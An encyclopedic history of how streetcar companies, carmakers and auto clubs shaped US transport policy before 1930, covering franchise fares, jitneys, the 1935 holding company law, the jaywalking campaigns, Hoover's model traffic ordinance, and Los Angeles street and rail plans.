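# Corporate influence on US transport policy, from carmakers and streetcars to automated vehicles

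## How city transit worked before 1930, and how companies influence policy

Corporate influence on transport policy is the effect companies have on government decisions about streets, roads and public transit (shared passenger transport that anyone can ride for a fare). In the United States, these companies have included makers of cars, buses, tires and fuel, and more recently ride-hailing firms such as Uber and developers of automated vehicles. Software in automated vehicles does all the driving, at least under set conditions, with no human ready to take over.

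Historians disagree about how much older companies, such as carmakers, caused the decline of public transit. A newer dispute is about whether that history is a fair guide to the companies building automated vehicles, and whether those companies should set the direction of transport policy, meaning which ways of travel get street space, money and legal protection. Arguments in both disputes start from the condition of city transit before most households owned a car. Transit was in worse condition then than the popular picture of thriving streetcars suggests.

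### Private companies on public streets

In 1915, Americans who rode to work in a city usually took a streetcar, an electric vehicle that ran on tracks in the street and was usually operated by a private company. In *Urban Mass Transit in the United States*, the historian Zachary Schrag traces this arrangement to the horse-drawn vehicles of the 1830s. Electric streetcars spread after 1889, and by 1902 they ran on 94 percent of street railway mileage. Public ownership was rare, though San Francisco opened a city-owned line in 1912, and Seattle and Detroit followed.

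Because the tracks lay in public streets, a company needed a franchise from the city, a contract that let it run transit on particular streets in return for certain duties. Companies commonly promised to put two workers on every car, clear snow from the streets on their routes and pave the space between their tracks. Most also promised to charge five cents indefinitely, however long the ride. Winstan Bond, in a study of the American nickel fare, contrasts this with Britain, where operators mostly charged by distance. City and state regulators added service standards, such as heated cars, safety devices and frequent stops.

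According to the Federal Electric Railways Commission (1920), a panel that President Woodrow Wilson appointed to study the industry's troubles, promoters believed that a long franchise with a five-cent fare would always be profitable. Many therefore issued bonus stock, which raised a company's paper value above the amount invested in it. In ordinary times the fixed fare also protected the companies. Many towns tried to push fares below the contract price, but the companies went to court to enforce the contract and won.

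A flat fare also has a drawback that takes longer to appear, because someone going ten blocks pays more than the ride costs to provide and someone going eight miles pays less. Some owners built long lines that lost money in order to raise the value of land they owned at the far end. Schrag's examples include Henry Huntington in Los Angeles and Francis Newlands in Washington.

According to evidence from the companies, taxes, paving and similar charges also took $60 million to $65 million a year between 1913 and 1918, about a tenth of operating revenue. The industry had reason to stress this burden, but by its own figures taxes rose only from 9.2 percent of operating expenses in 1902 to 10.1 percent in 1917. Such charges help explain the companies' thin margins, but not why so many companies failed within a few years of each other.

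### What inflation did to a five-cent fare

Wartime inflation explains much more. The annual consumer price index in the Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index, 1913-* stands at 10.0 for 1914 and 20.0 for 1920, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Historical Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (2021) gives the same two figures. To express a 1920 fare in 1914 money, multiply it by 10.0 and divide by 20.0. A company whose contract still held it to a nickel therefore collected

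5 cents × (10.0 ÷ 20.0) = 2.5 cents

per rider in 1914 money. It had lost half its real revenue on every passenger, and each passenger still needed a motorman, a conductor, power and track. To stand still it had to charge ten cents.

Consumer prices are a reasonable, though indirect, measure of a street railway's costs here. The Commission reported that railway motors and car equipment cost 87 percent more than in 1915, and steel plates 141 percent more. Motormen and conductors at the larger companies averaged about 31.5 cents an hour when the United States entered the war, and wartime labor awards later set rates of 38 to 48 cents.

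Many companies did raise their fares above five cents. By July 1920 the Commission had counted fare increases in more than 500 cities. The table shows the most common simple fares on the Commission's list and their value in 1914 money. It leaves out zone fares and transfer charges.

| Fare in July 1920 | Cities on the Commission's list | Value in 1914 money |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents (contract fare still in force) | not listed | 2.5 cents |
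| 6 cents | 149 | 3.0 cents |
| 7 cents | 145 | 3.5 cents |
| 8 cents | 30 | 4.0 cents |
| 10 cents | 69 | 5.0 cents |

Only the ten-cent cities, including Boston, had made up the whole loss. The fare increases in 500 cities came late, which helps explain why Schrag writes that companies begged legislatures for higher fares "usually in vain". The average fare rose by nearly 14 percent from 1917 to 1919, while consumer prices rose by about 35 percent.

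Law and local politics decided which transit companies could raise fares. The courts came to hold that riders had no permanent right to a fare written into a franchise, so a state could authorize a higher one. State commissions often granted temporary increases quickly, but the worst trouble arose where the franchise set the fare and the state had no power to change it. In Denver, the council allowed a six-cent fare, but the increase was repealed under a mayor who had campaigned on the five-cent fare. The company then cut wages, and a deadly strike followed.

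Cleveland had a different kind of contract, under which the fare moved automatically with the cost of service, the city supervised spending, and the owners earned an agreed return. The Commission judged that this had worked well through the industry's hardest years and recommended the principle to other cities. Voters in Chicago, Denver and Minneapolis rejected similar plans, largely because they did not trust the companies' valuations of their property.

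### Jitneys and receiverships

While costs rose, jitneys took some of the streetcars' best-paying riders. Jitneys were private cars whose owners sold rides along a streetcar route, usually for a nickel, or "jitney" in the slang of the day. Saltzman and Solomon's *Jitney Operations in the United States* reports early versions in the West by 1910 and 1911. The boom began in Los Angeles in 1914, during a recession that left many new car owners out of work. On some routes in Paterson, Bridgeport and Detroit, jitneys took as many as half of the streetcars' rush-hour passengers.

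The flat fare let jitney drivers work the short, busy trips near downtown, where a nickel more than covered the cost, and leave the long trips to the streetcar. In Bridgeport, jitneys carried about half the riders who stayed close to the center and none of those who went farthest out. Jitney drivers also used pavement that the street railway had laid and cleared of snow, without paying anything toward it.

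The number of jitneys is uncertain. Slater (1997), in *General Motors and the Demise of Streetcars*, gives a peak of 62,000 in 1915 and 6,000 by the end of 1916. Saltzman and Solomon cite a count of 24,000 for 1916, which a trade magazine reached by doubling its number of subscribers. Both accounts attribute the collapse to restrictions that cities and states imposed under pressure from street railways. These included liability bonds that could cost a driver a quarter to a half of net earnings, minimum hours, bans from the busiest streets, and speed limits of ten miles an hour.

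Many street railways failed financially even after they had beaten the jitneys. By the end of May 1919, 62 companies with 5,912 miles of track were in receivership, meaning that a court had put someone else in charge because the company could not pay its debts. Another 56 companies with 1,908 miles joined them by July 1920. The industry's net income fell from about $56 million in 1917 to about $20 million in 1918. In January 1921 the trade weekly Electric Railway Journal (1921) reported that a record 91 companies were in receivership, with 11.2 percent of the mileage. Figures from the time are far below the often repeated claim that half of all streetcar mileage was bankrupt by 1918. The companies in receivership included systems in New York, Pittsburgh, St. Louis, Denver and New Orleans.

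Private cars had little to do with this first crisis. The Commission considered them a weaker competitor to the streetcar than walking, and it reported that the number of rides was still growing. But Chicago went from one car for every 61 people in 1915 to one for every 11 in 1925, and the cars slowed the streetcars and took their passengers. When mass-produced cars became common, the industry already had worn track, heavy debts and a poor reputation, and investors had stopped lending to it.

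Transit companies that stayed in business had a growing reason to switch from streetcars to buses, because many taxes and paving duties applied only to streetcars. Slater argues that companies often decided to switch when a city ordered a street repaved.

### The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935

Many street railways survived the 1920s because a richer company owned them. Streetcars ran on electricity, and the same parent company often controlled both the streetcars and the power plant. By 1920 holding companies, which own shares in other companies, held about three quarters of the country's public utilities in whole or in part. The Commission criticized holding companies for draining cash from local lines to support inflated shares, but it also thought many lines would have failed before 1918 without a strong parent.

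Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act in 1935 to protect investors and consumers and to address what the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, calls widespread abuses in *The Regulation of Public-Utility Holding Companies* (1995). The law told the SEC to limit each holding company to a single connected utility system. A company could keep other businesses only if they were "reasonably incidental, or economically necessary or appropriate" to that system. Streetcars often failed this test. In *Engineers Public S. Co. v. Securities and Exchange Com'n* (1943), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, described a Virginia power company that also sold gas, ran streetcars and buses, and made ice. The SEC let it keep the ice business but ordered it to give up its streetcars and buses because it found they had no working connection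 to the company's electricity business.

Historians dispute how much damage the Act did. According to Schrag, it unintentionally forced many utilities to sell their street railways and cut the lines off from capital they needed. Saltzman and Solomon add that the forced sales left the lines short of management as well as money. Wilkins (1995), writing in a magazine for streetcar enthusiasts, accepts that streetcars lost a major source of support but notes that utilities were already trying to sell failing lines in smaller cities before the law passed.

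The dates suggest that the law played a limited role, at least at first. The SEC's duty to order sales began only in January 1938, and it issued its order to the Virginia company in September 1942. In 1949, the company that controlled Pittsburgh's streetcars was still in the D.C. Circuit fighting an order to give up its transportation interests. By Slater's figures, half of the American cities with public transit already ran only buses by 1937. Section 3 of the statute, *P.U.H.C.A. of 1935* (1935), also generally exempted holding companies that did business mainly within one state.

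This evidence has limits. Utilities that expected an order could sell early, so the law may have affected them before the order's date. Slater's figure counts cities, most of them small, and large cities still ran many streetcars in 1937. The Act most likely sped up the sale of lines that were already weak, and mattered more in bigger systems, where a parent company's money might have paid for new streetcars. No one has reliably measured its effect. One active buyer in these years was National City Lines, a bus holding company with ties to General Motors.

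### Five channels of influence, and a test

The fight over jitneys shows that carmakers were not the first transport companies to bend policy their way. A company can do so through five main channels:

- Owning the competitor: a company buys or finances a rival service and so gains a say in what it runs, what it buys and whether it survives.
- Lobbying: a company presses officials, directly or through a trade association, to adopt, change or block a rule.
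- Funding the experts: a company pays for the research, training or advice that officials then rely on.
- Shaping public opinion: a company uses advertising, news coverage or campaigns to change what voters regard as normal or fair.
- Writing the rules: a company drafts the text of a law, ordinance or standard that officials then adopt.

New Jersey's largest street railway, Public Service, tried to influence policy in more than one way. It sought state control of jitneys from 1915 and sued 36 operators in 1920, without success. In 1921 the legislature required new competitors to get state approval but exempted existing operators. The company then bought out most of those operators, and by 1925 it ran 800 of the state's roughly 1,600 city buses.

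A company can use a channel of influence without changing anything, so judging its effect requires asking what would probably have happened if the company had not acted. Slater, a businessman who rejects the theory that General Motors destroyed the streetcar, frames that whole debate as a question of whether buses would have replaced streetcars anyway. The answer has to come from indirect evidence, chiefly the trend before the company acted and what happened in similar places where it did not.

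New Jersey restricted jitneys less than most states, and in 1922 it had 27 percent of the nation's buses and 3 percent of its people. Slater concludes that rules written at the street railways' urging held buses back elsewhere. The comparison is strong evidence, but it is not conclusive. Saltzman and Solomon note that many jitney drivers never set aside money to replace their cars, and that parts and fuel grew scarce during the war, so some jitneys would have disappeared under any rules. The street railways' lobbying probably ended jitney service sooner and delayed buses in most cities, but no one can say exactly by how much.

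Comparisons between places have another weakness, because companies choose where to act. If a firm buys only transit systems that are already close to failure, many of its streetcar lines will close, but most of them would have closed under any owner.

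## Jaywalking laws and the rewriting of street rules in the 1920s

Street railways laid their tracks in roads that people also used on foot. The historian Peter Norton's *Street Rivals* (2007) describes streets around 1910 where pedestrians crossed wherever they liked, vendors worked from pushcarts and children played. Common law, which judges develop case by case, gave all of them an equal right to every part of the road. Speed limits were low, with a median state limit for cities of ten miles an hour in 1906. Indiana set a limit of eight that year and had raised it only to ten by 1919.

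Most judges protected pedestrians. One in Chicago ruled in 1913 that the streets belonged to the city, not to motorists, and an Illinois court later struck down a local rule requiring pedestrians to cross at right angles or on crosswalks. A safety expert wrote in 1923 that the average juror made the car's owner pay, whoever was at fault. New York police arrested small boys for playing in busy streets, but stopped because the arrests frightened the children and angered their parents. Most city newspapers routinely blamed the driver. Early safety campaigns did too, with posters of mothers holding limp children and parade floats that showed cars as demons.

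The death toll explains much of this anger. Norton estimates that traffic accidents probably killed well over 210,000 Americans from 1920 to 1929, three or four times as many as in the decade before. The National Conference on Street and Highway Safety (1924), which Secretary of Commerce Herbert Hoover called to address the problem, counted 22,600 deaths in 1923 and tied about 85 percent of the accidents to automobiles. With some 12 million cars in use, that is roughly one death a year for every 600 cars. At the next National Conference on Street and Highway Safety (1926), Hoover put the 1925 toll at 23,900. About three-quarters of those killed in cities were pedestrians.

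### The Cincinnati vote of 1923

Police could hardly enforce the low speed limits, so some residents wanted cars' speed to be limited mechanically. In June 1922 a committee in Cincinnati announced a petition for an ordinance requiring every car in the city to have a governor, a device that would keep it from going faster than 25 miles an hour. According to Norton, 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for the plan, which went to the voters in November 1923.

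The lawyer Eli Frankenstein chaired the committee, whose members included two railroad men, a letter carrier and the president of a rubber company, according to Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks*. Its whole budget of $1,392.66 came from one manufacturer, Walter Pentlarge, who had hit a four-year-old boy with his car in 1915. The committee told voters that their children's lives depended on the measure.

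The city's auto businesses organized the opposition, which raised $7,365.50 from about 2,200 donors. It bought full-page newspaper advertisements, compared with the supporters' quarter pages, and warned that the ordinance would keep out visiting drivers and cost the city business. Realtors predicted lower property values, and insurance executives predicted higher rates. The Chamber of Commerce, the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council all opposed the plan. The opponents also had a good technical argument, because a driver could shift into neutral and coast downhill with no limit on speed.

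The measure got 13 percent of the vote, with 14,012 people for speed governors and 92,427 against. Only a third as many people voted for it as had signed the petition. Some signers may not have been eligible to vote, and others may have signed without much thought, but the campaign probably changed many minds too. Money alone is a weak explanation for so large a defeat, since doctors and organized labor also opposed the plan. Many police chiefs supported the idea. In a 1926 survey by the magazine American City, 318 favored compulsory governors and 161 opposed them, though the limits they suggested averaged about 35 miles an hour.

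The vote alarmed carmakers, dealers, auto clubs and allied businesses, who called themselves "motordom", well beyond Cincinnati. Days before it, the trade magazine Motor Age warned dealers that traffic would someday limit their income if they did not help regulate it. Norton argues that this episode, more than any other, persuaded motordom that it had to fight for the car's place in the city. The national industry's main response came after the vote and concerned who was to blame for accidents.

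### Publicity against jaywalkers

The word "jaywalker" was older than the campaign. A jay was a country person who did not know how to behave in a city, and by 1909 Chicago chauffeurs were complaining that their driving would harm nobody if there were less jay walking. Some people first used the word for pedestrians who got in other pedestrians' way, and police officers then applied it to those who ignored their signals. When New York's police commissioner used it in 1915 for anyone who crossed in the middle of a block, the New York Times called it "a truly shocking name".

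Safety campaigns made the word "jaywalker" familiar. In Syracuse in 1913, a man in a Santa Claus suit denounced careless pedestrians through a megaphone. San Francisco's organizers pulled pedestrians into mock outdoor courtrooms in 1920, and in Grand Rapids in 1921, Boy Scouts handed out cards explaining that cutting corners had been acceptable when traffic was horse-drawn but was now dangerous. At a New York safety parade, a Model T repeatedly bumped a clown playing a jaywalker. Organizers relied on ridicule because arrests had not worked well. When Kansas City police tried to keep pedestrians out of the roadway, some women hit them with parasols, and the police relaxed enforcement.

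Local safety councils ran many of these campaigns, and local auto businesses usually backed them. In 1920 Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, warned his colleagues that publicity about deaths could soon bring severe restrictions on driving. To prevent this, he wanted to go further than the campaigns and persuade people that streets were made for vehicles. By 1923 his club was buying space in the Chicago Tribune to claim that reckless pedestrians caused almost 90 percent of collisions between cars and people. The city coroner answered that speeding cars were to blame.

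The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce (NACC), the trade association of every major carmaker except Ford, took up similar methods nationally in 1924. It supplied newspapers with blank accident forms, which reporters filled in and returned. NACC staff then assigned blame and sent the papers statistics and safety advice. Before any forms came back, George Graham, the car executive who proposed the service, announced its finding that pedestrians were at fault in most accidents. Hoover told the 1924 conference that more than 200 newspapers were analyzing local accidents daily with national associations, probably referring at least partly to this service. He blamed drivers more than Graham did, estimating that careless or incompetent motorists caused 35 to 50 percent of all accidents.

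In November 1924, Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic court magistrate, noticed that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalking for 70 to 90 percent of accidents, and he suspected the auto industry was behind this. Norton's search of five large newspapers gives the suspicion some support. Norton found forms of the word in 119 articles in all the years through 1922, and 124 uses in 1924 alone. The increase was sudden, but the counts cannot separate the effect of NACC's service from that of the safety campaigns or heavier traffic.

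Pedestrians tried to counter "jaywalker" with "jay driver". The term appeared in newspapers and even on the Chicago stage, but it did not last. Norton argues that it failed because it lacked a backer as powerful as motordom, and because a person in charge of a fast machine did not look like a simpleton.

### The Los Angeles ordinance of 1925

Los Angeles combined the publicity with a law. The city's police had already ordered pedestrians to stay out of the roadway except to cross, with no visible effect. The Automobile Club of Southern California then paid for signs that prohibited jaywalking, although the word did not appear in the traffic code. In 1922 the club joined other groups in the Los Angeles Traffic Commission, a private coalition despite its official-sounding name. Electric railways had representatives on the commission, but auto interests dominated it. Its president was Paul Hoffman,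 the top regional salesman for the carmaker Studebaker.

In July 1924 the commission hired Miller McClintock, a 29-year-old former English teacher who was finishing a Harvard doctorate in municipal government. He drafted an ordinance, the city council approved it in November, and it took effect in January 1925. On downtown streets, pedestrians had to stay within crosswalks and obey traffic signals. Where there was no signal, they could stop oncoming cars by raising a hand. McClintock told the press that the old rule of equal rights in the whole roadway had to "give way before the requirements of modern transportation".

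The auto club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while it prepared the public. In the last week of the delay, every radio station in the city broadcast nightly talks on the rules. Police at first blew whistles at offenders instead of fining them, so that passersby would stare. This also kept most cases away from judges who might have ruled for the pedestrian. Voters approved a bond issue the club had proposed for pedestrian tunnels near schools, and the club chose the first forty sites.

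Pedestrians gained less from the new rules than drivers did. The Los Angeles Times reported that nobody used the right to stop traffic with a raised hand, because no pedestrian believed the cars would stop. Los Angeles was an unusually easy place to try such rules. It had just over two people per car, compared with four to ten in most cities, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Chicago Traffic Congestion Relieved by Advice*. E. B. Lefferts, who ran the auto club's campaign, admitted that pedestrian control was not hard to sell to people already "motor-minded".

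### Hoover's conferences and the 1928 model ordinance

Hoover's conferences turned rules like these into a national model. They met in 1924 and 1926, and again in 1930 under a later Secretary of Commerce, Robert Lamont. They could not pass laws, but they wrote model laws for states and cities to adopt. The Commerce Department organized and paid for them jointly with national associations, including the American Automobile Association (AAA), NACC, the National Safety Council, and the associations of taxicab owners, insurers, and steam and electric railways. No pedestrians' organization was among them, although women's clubs and labor unions took part in the first meeting.

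Eight committees prepared the 1924 conference.

| Committee, 1924 | Chairman | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | W. M. Steuart | Director, Bureau of the Census |
| Traffic control | Roy P. Britton | Chairman of AAA's legislative committee; president, Automobile Club of Missouri |
| Construction and engineering | Frank Page | Chairman, North Carolina State Highway Commission |
| City planning and zoning | F. A. Delano | President, American Civic Association |
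| Insurance | S. S. Huebner | Professor, University of Pennsylvania |
| Education | A. W. Whitney | National Bureau of Casualty & Surety Underwriters |
| Motor vehicle | H. M. Crane | President, Society of Automotive Engineers |
| Public relations | George M. Graham | Vice-president, Chandler Motor Car Co.; chairman of NACC's safety committee |

Only three of the eight chairmen represented motorists or the car industry, but two of them led important committees. Britton's dealt with traffic control. Graham, who had proposed NACC's accident news service, led the one that became the steering committee for the next conference and shaped its program. In 1925 and 1926 a vice-president of the American Bar Association chaired a new committee on uniform laws. Its secretary came from AAA, and J. Allen Davis, a lawyer for the Automobile Club of Southern California, drafted its text. The result was the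 Uniform Vehicle Code, a set of model state laws that the conference approved in 1926.

Cities still had conflicting rules, so in July 1927 Hoover appointed a committee of about 100 men to write a model city ordinance. The committee studied the ordinances of about 100 cities and towns, sent out 10,000 copies of a draft in May 1928 and finished the text that August, according to *The Uniform Vehicle Code and the Model Municipal Traffic Ordinance* (1928), an address by A. B. Barber, the conferences' director. Barber and the drafting committee's secretary, C. W. Stark, both worked for the United States Chamber of Commerce.

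The revised text, in the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety's *Model Municipal Traffic Ordinance* (1930), divided the street in this way:

- At a crosswalk without a signal or police officer, the driver had to yield to the pedestrian, whether or not the city had painted lines there.
- Anywhere else in the roadway, the pedestrian had to yield to vehicles.
- At a signal, the right of way went to whoever had the green light. A city could choose a stricter version that forbade pedestrians to cross against the red, or between two neighboring signals except on a crosswalk.
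- Drivers and pedestrians both had to take due care everywhere.

The basic version therefore still let pedestrians cross in the middle of a block but took away their equal claim to the street there. The explanatory notes acknowledged that pedestrians had held equal rights for centuries, but said they could not assert them in practice and proposed that they "surrender" some of those rights in return for protection at crosswalks. At the 1924 conference, Hoover had still told delegates that pedestrians had equal rights on the open streets.

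Streetcar passengers gained some protection, since drivers had to stop behind a streetcar that was loading unless the city had set up a safety zone. Drivers also had to leave the tracks when the motorman signaled. But according to the notes, street railways had no exclusive right to any part of the street, and the model left streetcars in the same lanes as the cars slowing them down.

Motordom actively promoted the ordinance. NACC's directors endorsed it in September 1928 and, in the leaflet *25 High Points of the Model Municipal Traffic Ordinance* (1928), urged every city to adopt it. NACC also asked its dealers to help. By late 1930 New Jersey, New York and Wisconsin had put most of it into state law. Supporters could also point to San Francisco, where the Market Street Railway reported 24.7 percent fewer pedestrian accidents after the city adopted a similar ordinance, though Barber, who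 cited the figure, was promoting such ordinances.

### McClintock's bureau at Harvard

Carmakers paid to train some of the people cities needed to run the new street rules. In 1926 Studebaker gave Harvard $10,000 a year for two years to study street traffic, according to The Harvard Crimson's *$10,000 a Year for Traffic Study Given by Studebaker* (1926). Harvard named the new research bureau after Studebaker's president, Albert Russel Erskine, and made McClintock its director. The grant came about through Hoffman, who had led the Los Angeles Traffic Commission when it hired McClintock two years earlier.

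The bureau surveyed traffic for cities including Chicago, San Francisco and Boston, and its advice did not always please drivers. Its engineers wanted to end all curb parking in Chicago's downtown Loop. Merchants objected that parked cars brought them 25 to 50 percent of their customers, so the surveyors interviewed nearly 100,000 shoppers and found that the share was 1.5 percent. The city banned parking there, and one large delivery firm said its vehicles moved 25 percent faster.

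The ban shows that the bureau could recommend something that inconvenienced car owners. It also served the bureau's main aim of getting more traffic through the existing streets. McClintock had argued for this in Los Angeles before Studebaker gave Harvard anything, so the company probably did not buy his opinion. It gave him a university post, staff and access to city governments.

The industry continued to fund the bureau. The Harvard Crimson's *Traffic Research to Continue at Harvard* (1935) reported that the Automobile Manufacturers Association gave it $54,250 in December 1935, including $21,000 for 15 fellowships for college graduates. McClintock said then that professionals throughout the field applied principles his bureau had developed. He had an interest in saying so, but carmakers had clearly become important funders of a new profession that advised cities on how to use their streets.

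### Did motordom change what streets were for?

Norton (2008), in *Fighting Traffic*, uses these events in a larger argument, which he had outlined in *Street Rivals*. Most historians had explained the car-centered city by the contest between cars and streetcars, and some had explained the outcome by consumer choice. Scott Bottles, for example, concluded from the history of Los Angeles that the public had chosen the car. Norton thinks the main obstacle to cars was a belief older than that contest, that streets were for everyone and that anyone who drove fast was responsible for the harm. Speed was the reason to buy a car, so under this belief a driver who used it as intended was misusing the street. Before engineers could rebuild cities for cars, motordom had to persuade people that pedestrians were the ones out of place. By 1930, Norton argues, most people had accepted this, willingly or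 not.

The rival explanation is that heavier traffic would have produced similar rules without any campaign, because the roadway became too dangerous to share and police had good reason to separate cars from people. Some of the evidence supports this. Kansas City began arresting jaywalkers in 1912, according to Bunk's *Peter Norton*, a page on a history website. Cities began painting crosswalks in about 1915. In 1917 Cincinnati confined pedestrians to sidewalks and crosswalks, and its police arrested people who disobeyed. Stark's 1928 article *The Model Municipal Traffic Ordinance* called the provisions on pedestrians "not revolutionary" because a number of communities already had such rules. The 1923 vote in Cincinnati also suggests that few city voters wanted cars forcibly limited to 25 miles an hour, even though most residents did not own a car.

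Norton argues that the early rules mostly failed. Pedestrians ignored the painted lines, judges were hostile, and police gave up enforcing the rules until publicity had made jaywalking embarrassing. Cincinnati's 1917 rules also limited cars to 8 miles an hour downtown and 15 in residential districts in return for the limits on pedestrians, whereas the 1928 ordinance kept the restrictions on pedestrians but left speed limits to state law. Two in three police chiefs had favored speed governors in 1926, but NACC's 25 points did not mention them.

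Motordom's intentions are much better documented than its effects. Hayes, Graham and Lefferts openly explained their aims. Measuring their effect would require comparing cities that had the campaign with cities that had as many cars but no campaign, which is difficult because the publicity was national by 1924. Los Angeles is a poor test because it had both the strongest campaign and the most cars per person.

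Signals, crosswalks and some limits on walking in the road would very probably have come without the car industry's influence, because thousands of pedestrians were dying every year and police were already writing rules. The industry's effect is easier to see in how fast a single set of rules spread and how readily officials and newspapers came to blame pedestrians. On busy streets, even in Los Angeles, most people kept crossing wherever they thought it was safe. Juries had once made drivers pay almost automatically for hitting a pedestrian in the middle of a block, but under the new rules that pedestrian had usually failed to yield.

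## Los Angeles street plans, the rejected rail plan and parking rules

In the 1920s Los Angeles had to decide how much more street space to build, whether to run trains above or below the streets, and where drivers could park. Growing traffic made these decisions urgent. Registered cars in Los Angeles County rose from 161,846 in 1920 to 806,264 in 1930, according to Curbed LA's *Old photos show the evolution of transportation in LA* (2017).

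Two private companies ran the rail lines. The Los Angeles Railway operated yellow streetcars, mostly in and around downtown. Pacific Electric, a subsidiary of the Southern Pacific Railroad, ran red cars to places such as Pasadena and Long Beach.

### The parking ban of 1920

Henry Osborne, chief engineer of the city's utilities board, recommended banning parking on downtown streets. He hoped to speed up both streetcars and moving cars, according to *Concrete Utopia* (Roth, 2007), a history of the region's roads. Business leaders liked the idea at first. In November 1919 the whole city council and many members of a businessmen's association met over lunch, where opinion settled in favor of a ban, according to a newspaper report quoted in *A History of Parking in a City Made for Wheels*.

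The streetcar companies stood to gain because their streetcars shared the road with other traffic. Pacific Electric's president thought the worst of the competition from cars was over. In remarks republished by Los Angeles Metro, the region's present transit agency, he predicted that high costs, crowded roads and uncertain parking would discourage people from driving.

The downtown parking ban covered the streets from First to Ninth and from Figueroa to Los Angeles Street, according to the L.A. Daily Mirror's *Downtown Parking Ban to Ease Traffic* (2010). That is about ninety blocks. The rules took effect on April 10, 1920, and applied from 9:30 a.m. to 6:15 p.m., according to Bicknell's *April 10*. Downtown merchants lost customers, and suburban women complained that the ban made shopping too hard. The actress Clara Kimball Young helped lead a protest parade of cars. The Los Angeles Times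 (2021) reports that the council backed down within a few weeks. By 1924 drivers could park for 45 minutes during most of the day, and the city cleared parked cars from the main downtown streets only for the evening rush.

Roth's account of the protest includes merchants and shoppers but no carmakers. The merchants changed sides because the rule, which had looked sensible in November, was costing them sales in April.

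### The Major Traffic Street Plan of 1924

Osborne had wanted a citywide grid of wide roads since 1916, and he helped create the Los Angeles Traffic Commission, the private coalition behind the 1925 traffic code. In December 1923 the commission hired three city planners, Olmsted, Bartholomew and Cheney, to design a street system. Their report the following May, *A Major Traffic Street Plan for Los Angeles* (1924), proposed widening, extending and connecting streets across 144 square miles. Of the fifteen cities the planners compared, Los Angeles used the smallest share of its downtown for roadway, less than a quarter.

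The commission's members paid for the work. *Traffic Problem in Los Angeles*, by the commission's secretary (Snethen, 1926), lists among them the Automobile Club of Southern California, the car dealers' association, oil companies, taxi and trucking firms, the dry-goods merchants, the telephone company and both streetcar companies. David Pontius of Pacific Electric was the commission's senior vice-president, and the Los Angeles Railway's transportation manager sat on its executive committee.

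The clearest link to a manufacturer is the commission's president, Paul Hoffman of Studebaker. There is little evidence that carmakers were involved more widely, and Snethen named no manufacturer among the subscribers.

The Auto Club had much more influence. Wealthy hobbyists founded it in 1900, and by the 1920s it sold its members maps and insurance, put up road signs and campaigned on highway spending. It commissioned its own street plan in 1921, and Olmsted and his co-authors took many of their recommendations from that plan and from one the commission published in 1922. The club's general counsel was the commission's treasurer, and one of the club's directors, Henry Keller, chaired the committee that ran the project. Roth points out that men such as Keller and Harry Chandler, the publisher of the Los Angeles Times, also served on the boards of other business groups. They drove cars, but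 they also dealt in land, and new roads raised its value.

Although car interests led the commission, its planners wanted streetcars to have priority where downtown streets were full. They used a count from December 17, 1923, which the Los Angeles Railway had compiled from the utility board's figures. Between five and six in the evening, 34,449 cars and trucks and 1,436 streetcars moved through the central blocks. The average car held 1.67 people and the average streetcar 77.7. Treating the trucks as cars gives

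34,449 × 1.67 ≈ 57,500 people by car and truck

1,436 × 77.7 ≈ 111,600 people by streetcar

Streetcars made up 4 percent of the vehicles and carried about two-thirds of the people. The gap between streetcars and cars was smaller over a longer day and a wider area, with 750,000 passengers on the street railways and 643,000 in cars. Olmsted and colleagues recommended separate streets for cars and streetcars where possible, and expected the city to extend its parking restrictions, perhaps to the whole day on the busiest streets.

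They also doubted that wider streets would end congestion. They wrote that if a city doubled a street's capacity, traffic would grow until the street was as crowded as before. They still favored building, because a better-connected system would move more people and goods and waste less of the space the city already had.

Voters adopted the plan in November 1924 and approved a first group of 26 projects. Two years later they agreed to a five-year property tax of nine cents on every $100 of assessed value, which the city expected to raise $9 million for a second group (Spitzzeri, 2021, *From Point A to Point B*).

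The same voters rejected the most ambitious road proposed. Chandler and the lawyer Henry O'Melveny wanted to turn Wilshire Boulevard into a highway averaging 240 feet wide, with eleven ornamental arches, and the Auto Club helped pay the designer. Landowners along the route wanted shops there instead and persuaded the council to rezone part of the street for business, which would have made the land too expensive for the highway. O'Melveny forced a citywide vote on the rezoning, and voters upheld it by 61 percent to 39. The Auto Club had stepped back before the vote because its bylaws forbade it to take sides on zoning.

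### The rail plan of 1925 and the station vote of 1926

The Traffic Commission also asked for a rail plan, and in January 1924 the city and county hired the Chicago engineering firm Kelker, De Leuw & Co. to prepare one. The firm delivered its *Report and Recommendations on a Comprehensive Rapid Transit Plan* in April 1925. It proposed four rapid transit lines, with trains running on their own tracks clear of street traffic, to serve Hollywood, the San Fernando Valley and the east and south sides. Streetcars and buses would feed the lines under a single management. The first stage would cost $133,385,000, or about $130 for each of the city's roughly one million residents.

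Fares could not cover that cost. Los Angeles had the lowest population density of any large American city, mainly because most families lived in detached houses. Boston was much denser and had put $44.5 million of public money into its subways, yet its riders paid an average of 8.8 cents. Kelker, De Leuw & Co. therefore recommended splitting the cost between riders, the owners of property near the lines and the general public. The firm proposed putting only about a quarter of the first-stage rapid transit track underground and most of the rest on elevated structures, because even the cheapest subway cost two to four times as much.

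The elevated tracks also drew the plan into a dispute over a railroad station. State regulators and many civic leaders wanted the three transcontinental railroads to share one new station near the Plaza, the city's oldest square. The railroads resisted and offered instead to build elevated tracks that would take Pacific Electric's trains off downtown streets. Chandler's newspaper campaigned for the station and attacked elevated railways as ugly and noisy. In April 1926 voters endorsed a union station and, by a much narrower margin, the Plaza site.

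The engineers' plan was not on the ballot, so its defeat was indirect. A later Los Angeles Times article, *70 Years Later, Los Angeles Is Still Stalled in a Rail Fantasy*, attributes the plan's failure largely to the fight over the station. Cost was probably at least as important. The city could widen streets one project at a time, but a rail line was of little use until most of it was finished. The plan would also have required taxpayers to support a privately run system.

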